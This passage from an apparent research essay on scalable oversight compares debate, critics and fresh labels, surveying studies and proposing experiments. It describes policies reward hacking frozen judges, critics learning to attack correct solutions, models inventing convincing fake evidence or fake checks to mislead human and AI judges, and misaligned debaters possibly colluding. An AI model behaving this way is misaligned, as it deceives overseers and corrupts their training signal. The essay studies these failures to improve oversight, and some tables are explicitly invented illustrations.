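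Accuracy can rise even under such a bad judge because the solver learns from differences in reward. It can improve as long as the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 60% of solutions are right, the average reward is 0.14, so a right solution earns 0.06 more than average and a wrong one earns 0.09 less. If the critic gets good enough to win every time, all solutions earn zero and the solver has nothing to learn from. This may partly explain why accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's runs without word limits.

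The two experiments differed in several ways, so nobody can tell which difference protected DeepMind's judge. The other team's starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of its problems, which came from an easier dataset. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the policy's weights. The other experiment also included a longer debate in which the critic spoke last, so the solver couldn't answer its final attack. DeepMind's strict limit on critiques may have protected the judge, because removing it brought back the same kind of exploitation.

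### Debate or fresh labels

Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely to keep working as models improve than updating a reward model during training is, because in debate the policy itself helps the judge. If a stronger policy makes a subtler mistake, the critic is equally strong and might find it. Updating the reward model requires fresh labels from an overseer who can recognize the mistake, and the policy can exploit the old reward model until those labels arrive.

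This is a reasonable argument, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the judge was frozen in every version. The 45% also isn't comparable with the 80% or more that Ye and Benton recovered by refreshing their proxy, because DeepMind measured from a higher baseline, the peak of a policy already trained with a judge.

A critic can point out mistakes that the judge would recognize, but it can't provide new information about what people want. If the judge favors long summaries, as the engineers do, an objection to length wouldn't win, so the critic has no incentive to raise it. New labels from an overseer without that preference could correct the bias. Critiques are more likely than new labels to help with errors that the overseer can't find unaided.

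In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team suggest that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in it unless developers add a safeguard. Debate and fresh labels might each serve as one. The team also warns that debate assumes both sides are trying to win. Two models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so the method is meant for models that don't yet do this.

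No published experiment seems to have compared spending on a critic with spending the same amount on fresh labels and retraining the judge. A fair test would start every run from the same policy and judge. One group of runs would spend the extra money on a critic, another on fresh labels and retraining, and a third would split it between them. The experimenters would compare the policies at the end of training, since a developer without correct answers can't tell when performance peaked. They would also need a task on which the judge has some lasting bias, because maths problems with definite answers are the most favourable case for debate.

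## Testing whether better oversight produced a better policy

Researchers can score an oversight method by how often its judgements are right, or by how well a policy performs after training on them. Most studies of debate and critiques report only the first measure, because the second requires a training run for every method. A judge's accuracy, like a reward model's benchmark score, can be a poor predictor of how well the trained policy performs.

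### Checking the overseer against experts

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires right answers to compare against, and these are hard to get for the tasks that most need better oversight. A design called sandwiching therefore uses tasks that experts can do but that unaided non-experts and current AI systems can't do reliably. Non-experts attempt the task with a model's help, and the researchers compare their answers with the experts'. The name refers to the model's position between the two groups.

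Suppose residents of a flood-prone town pick the more accurate summary 55% of the time alone and 70% of the time with an AI assistant, while hydrologists pick it 90% of the time. The assistant closes 15 of the 35 points between residents and hydrologists, or 43% of the gap.

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) tried this with a simple form of assistance, a chat with an unreliable language model. Participants answered questions from MMLU and, under a time limit, multiple-choice questions about long stories from QuALITY. People with the assistant did substantially better than either the model or people alone.

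In a later debate experiment, described in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues let the debaters read a QuALITY story that the judge couldn't see. Debate beat consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent, and its advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive. Zachary Kenton's team then tested weak judges on maths, code, logic and images in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller, and debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked rather than from better checking.

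### What a critic adds to a weak judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal designed that study to test the checking itself. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. A weaker judge saw the problem and the solution and decided whether the solution was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model also read the solution and chose whether to argue for or against it, a choice most earlier debates did not allow. The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all of which a program can mark.

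They measured the judge with macro-F1, which, like the Matthews correlation coefficient, penalizes a judge who nearly always gives the same verdict. For one kind of verdict, such as "correct",

F1 = 2 · hits / (2 · hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%. The F1 for "correct" is 140/170, or 0.82, but the F1 for "incorrect" is 0, so macro-F1 is only 0.41.

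The last column below gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it checked the solution for itself, with consultancy first and debate second:

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1, in points | Judge checked the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
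| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

With a simpler judge prompt, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points, so debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three pairings. The changes in the other two were not statistically significant. Where debate helped, it lowered the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 points and hardly changed the share of correct solutions the judge rejected. On code, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't produce the same benefit, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit.

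Elasky and colleagues think that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critique instead of checking the solution. But five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The three that benefited also had the most capable models, so general ability might explain the pattern.

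Where debate helped, the judge ended up within three points of the critic's macro-F1, mostly by adopting the critic's judgments. That was harmless here because nobody rewarded the critic for winning. A critic trained for reward may give different judgments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic learned to attack correct solutions. These gains in label accuracy may therefore not survive training.

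### Why accepting wrong answers does more harm

Elasky and colleagues consider wrong acceptances more serious for training than wrong rejections, because wrong acceptances reward the policy for flawed reasoning, while wrong rejections only withhold a reward that a good answer deserved.

If labeling errors are purely random, ten extra percentage points of wrong acceptances narrow the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers exactly as much as ten extra points of wrong rejections.

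The asymmetry appears when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose a policy's answers are right 60% of the time, plainly wrong 36% of the time, and wrong but finished off with a convincing fake check 4% of the time. A developer can choose between two judges:

- The lenient judge rejects a random tenth of right answers and all plainly wrong ones, but accepts every fake check. It is right about 90% of answers.
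- The strict judge rejects every wrong answer, but also rejects a quarter of the right ones because they use an unfamiliar method. It is right about 85% of answers.

Under the lenient judge, a right answer earns an average reward of 0.9 and a fake check earns 1. In the exact solution to the penalized objective with β = 0.02, this 0.1 difference multiplies the odds of a fake check over a right answer by e^(0.1/0.02), or about 148, so fake checks rise from 4% of answers to about 91%. The strict judge is less accurate but trains a far better policy, which learns to use familiar methods and gets nearly all its answers right.

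Wrong rejections are harmful in other cases. If the unfamiliar method is the only one that works on some problems, training with the strict judge will make the policy stop solving them.

### People and AI judges

Most of these judges are AI models standing in for people, which would be misleading if people respond to debate differently. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested both human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They chose ten little-known subjects in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote pairs of statements about them, one true and one false. Roughly half the participants started with a false general belief about their subject. Each participant picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

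Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But the debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen by almost nine points even if the debates had only confused people into guessing at random. The remaining 7.6 points are a more cautious, and modest, estimate of how much debate helped.

The results for AI judges were more mixed than the title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro when they were instructed to start with a true or false belief about the subject. Strong judges that already answer most questions correctly have less room to improve than people who don't.

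The study's results suggest two simple ways to get better labels from people. The first is to combine several people's votes after the debate, weighted by confidence, which gave 65.3% accuracy. Letting groups discuss the debate added nothing. The second is to keep only the confident judgements. Across Carro and colleagues' single-judge and discussion experiments, people were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, but the 27.6% of judgements made with at least 85% reported confidence were right 75% of the time. If the mistakes are random, then by the earlier formula 100 unfiltered judgements are worth about 5 perfect labels, and the 28 confident ones among them are worth about 7. A developer could therefore do better by discarding nearly three quarters of the labels, unless the confident ones come mainly from easy subjects.

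Nobody trained a policy on any of these judgements.

### Letting best-of-n stand in for training

Best-of-n sampling can show what a policy would learn from a judge, using less compute than training the policy. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment used this method to compare debate formats by the accuracy of the answers they select.

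For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longer format, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge gave the probability that each solution was correct after reading its critique. The researchers could then simulate any amount of optimization without generating more text. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of N, best-of-n selects it with probability

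(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With N = 50 and n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected, and the top five have a combined 65% chance. To simulate a stronger critic, the researchers applied the same formula to the critiques, but favoured those that lowered the judge's score most. They then selected among solutions by their scores after that criticism.

The experiment used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles) and miniF2F (proofs in Lean). Without a critic, selecting for the judge's approval made the programming solutions less accurate, even though the judge approved of them more. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy on programming and also helped on the proofs. Adding a reply to the critic helped further on programming and puzzles but made the proofs worse. Selecting for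 stronger critiques made no detectable difference.

Kenton and colleagues found nearly the opposite during training, where a critic that didn't learn alongside the policy was no better than having no critic. The tasks and models differed, but best-of-n may also miss the reason a critic has to keep learning. It treats each question separately, so it can't show a trick learned on one question spreading to the others. It also selects only from the starting policy's outputs. If a trick appears in one output in 10,000, a pool of 50 solutions has about a 0.5% chance of containing it. A training run with 100,000 outputs would produce it about ten times, and could make it more common each time.

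Arcadia's debaters also worked without hidden reasoning, so some critics raised several false objections before finding the real flaw. Those false objections could make the judge distrust them. The pool of solutions, critiques and replies cost about 500 dollars per question, which limits the method to small samples, but it is still a sensible way to reject a debate format before paying for training.

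### Judges facing trained models

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model argued for opposite answers to QuALITY questions, and training with a version of DPO increased the probability of speeches that won the judge's confidence. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

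Judge accuracy was 4 points higher with fully trained debaters than with debaters who had only learned to imitate earlier transcripts. Training consultants made them more convincing but didn't make the judge more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before. Consultants began to repeat themselves, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

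The researchers also used GPT-4o, which had not been involved in training, as a second judge of the arguments. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned to make arguments that worked on the training judge in particular. Any developer can use this check without knowing the correct answers.

The result is encouraging because the judge became more accurate on arguments optimized to persuade it. But the researchers assigned each debater its answer, and one of the two answers was always wrong, so the training taught the model to argue well for either side. The experiment didn't test whether the model would choose the right answer more often by itself.

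Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both the policy and its human judges. They trained one policy to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For code they had too few human labels, so the reward was passing the two easiest tests for each problem, a rough imitation of how people had checked programs in a pilot study. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program:

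| Training reward | People's error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Code, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained policies' outputs 6 to 14 points more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. With the specific reward model, people judged the outputs less accurately than chance. They spent at least as long on these outputs as on those from before training, so lack of effort wasn't the cause. The policies had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to write tangled programs that passed the tests people were likely to try.

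These numbers need a serious qualification because the reward models for the question task never saw the story, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found when they examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The policy saw so little of the story that in about 86–88% of cases the text it had didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and training could mainly teach it to sound correct.

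Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model and made some smaller changes. With the general reward model, training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the newer model or the smaller changes also mattered. They didn't repeat the human study or test the specific reward model. About 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short.

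The original experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models this misleading, but it still shows that people's accuracy as judges depends on which policy they are judging. The correction also suggests how much harm can result when a reward model isn't given the information needed to judge an answer, such as the critique or debate behind an overseer's label.

### When the two scores disagree

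A judge can be accurate on ordinary outputs and still train a bad policy, because training pushes the policy toward outputs the judge misjudges. Measuring the judge's accuracy again on outputs from late in training would reveal this. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, testing people only on the starting policy's outputs would have missed the fall in their accuracy.

More accurate labels can also have no effect on the policy because the reward model doesn't learn what made them more accurate, as in the *EditScore* experiment. Testing the overseer again wouldn't reveal this problem, even on outputs from late in policy training.

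Arcadia Alignment points out that the policy can also improve when the judge doesn't. A method with disappointing label accuracy may therefore still be worth a short training run.

### A four-way test

Researchers could train four policies from the same starting point to find where an improvement disappears. Two would use an AI judge alone, and two would use the same judge assisted by a critic. In each pair, one policy would train on a reward model fitted to the judge's labels, and the other directly on the judge's scores.

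All four runs should have the same budget. Suppose a plain judgement costs 4 cents and an assisted one 10 cents. For $4,000, the researchers can buy 100,000 plain judgements or 40,000 assisted ones, so assistance has to improve the judgements enough to make up for having fewer of them. An extra run with 100,000 assisted labels would show how much the smaller number of labels affects the result. The direct runs will also differ in length, so the researchers should plot accuracy against both cost and the number of outputs.

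They also need correct answers that neither the models nor the people choosing the training settings can see. Kenton and colleagues used their maths answers this way and published full training curves, which makes their experiment a good model for the two direct runs. The answers need careful checking first. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that machine-made correctness labels were often wrong, and that its researchers abandoned several datasets, including APPS, because of poor answers. Wen and colleagues took the programming problems in their experiment from APPS.

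Here are some invented results, for a policy that starts at 50% accuracy and would reach 80% if it trained on the correct answers:

| Training signal | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain labels, through a reward model | 64% | 56% |
| Assisted labels, through a reward model | 65% | 58% |
| Plain judge, direct | 66% | 58% |
| Assisted judge, direct | 71% | 70% |

At the end of training, assistance adds 12 points when the judge scores outputs directly but only 2 points through a reward model. These gains close 55% (12/22) and 8% (2/24) of the gap between each plain run and the 80% ceiling. About ten points of the benefit are lost somewhere in the reward model. Comparing the peaks would have shown gains of only 5 points and 1 point, because in this example direct assistance helps mostly by preventing a later fall in accuracy.

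If assistance had added only 2 points in the direct runs as well, the reward model wouldn't be the main problem. The researchers should then check whether the policy had learned to fool the assisted judge. If assistance had added 12 points in both kinds of run, they could keep the reward model and avoid judging every output.

The final accuracies can't show whether the reward model failed to learn from the better labels or learned from them and then failed on the policy's new outputs. For that, the researchers need to test the judge and the reward model on outputs from both ends of training. The percentages below average the accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. Either case could lie behind the results above:

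| Accuracy | Case A, plain | Case A, assisted | Case B, plain | Case B, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, on early outputs | 75% | 85% | 75% | 85% |
| Reward model, on early outputs | 73% | 75% | 73% | 83% |
| Reward model, on late outputs | 60% | 61% | 60% | 61% |
| Judge, on late outputs | 70% | 82% | 70% | 82% |

In case A, assistance makes the judge ten points more accurate, but the reward model gains only two points, even on the kind of output it trained on. A larger reward model, or one that also trains on the critiques, might help. In case B, the reward model gains the full ten points at first but loses nearly all of them as the outputs change. The assisted judge is still right 82% of the time on the later outputs, so fresh labels should help. If the judge's accuracy had also dropped to about 60%, fresh labels would mostly repeat the judge's mistakes.

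One run of each kind would be too noisy to measure the ten-point loss precisely. If final accuracy varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the estimate of the loss would be accurate only to within about 8 points. Four runs of each kind, 16 in total, would narrow that to about 4 points.

Training directly against human overseers would be impossibly slow, but best-of-n could replace it. Engineers could check eight summaries of each of 100 flood reports, with and without a critic, and pick the best summary of each report. Reward models trained on earlier plain and assisted labels would choose from the same summaries, and hydrologists who had seen none of the labels would grade all the choices. At 50 dollars a check, the checks without a critic would cost 40,000 dollars. This test would be sandwiching with a reward model added, and it could detect case A. The developer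 would learn little about case B, because choosing the best of eight moves the outputs only about 1.2 nats from the starting policy.
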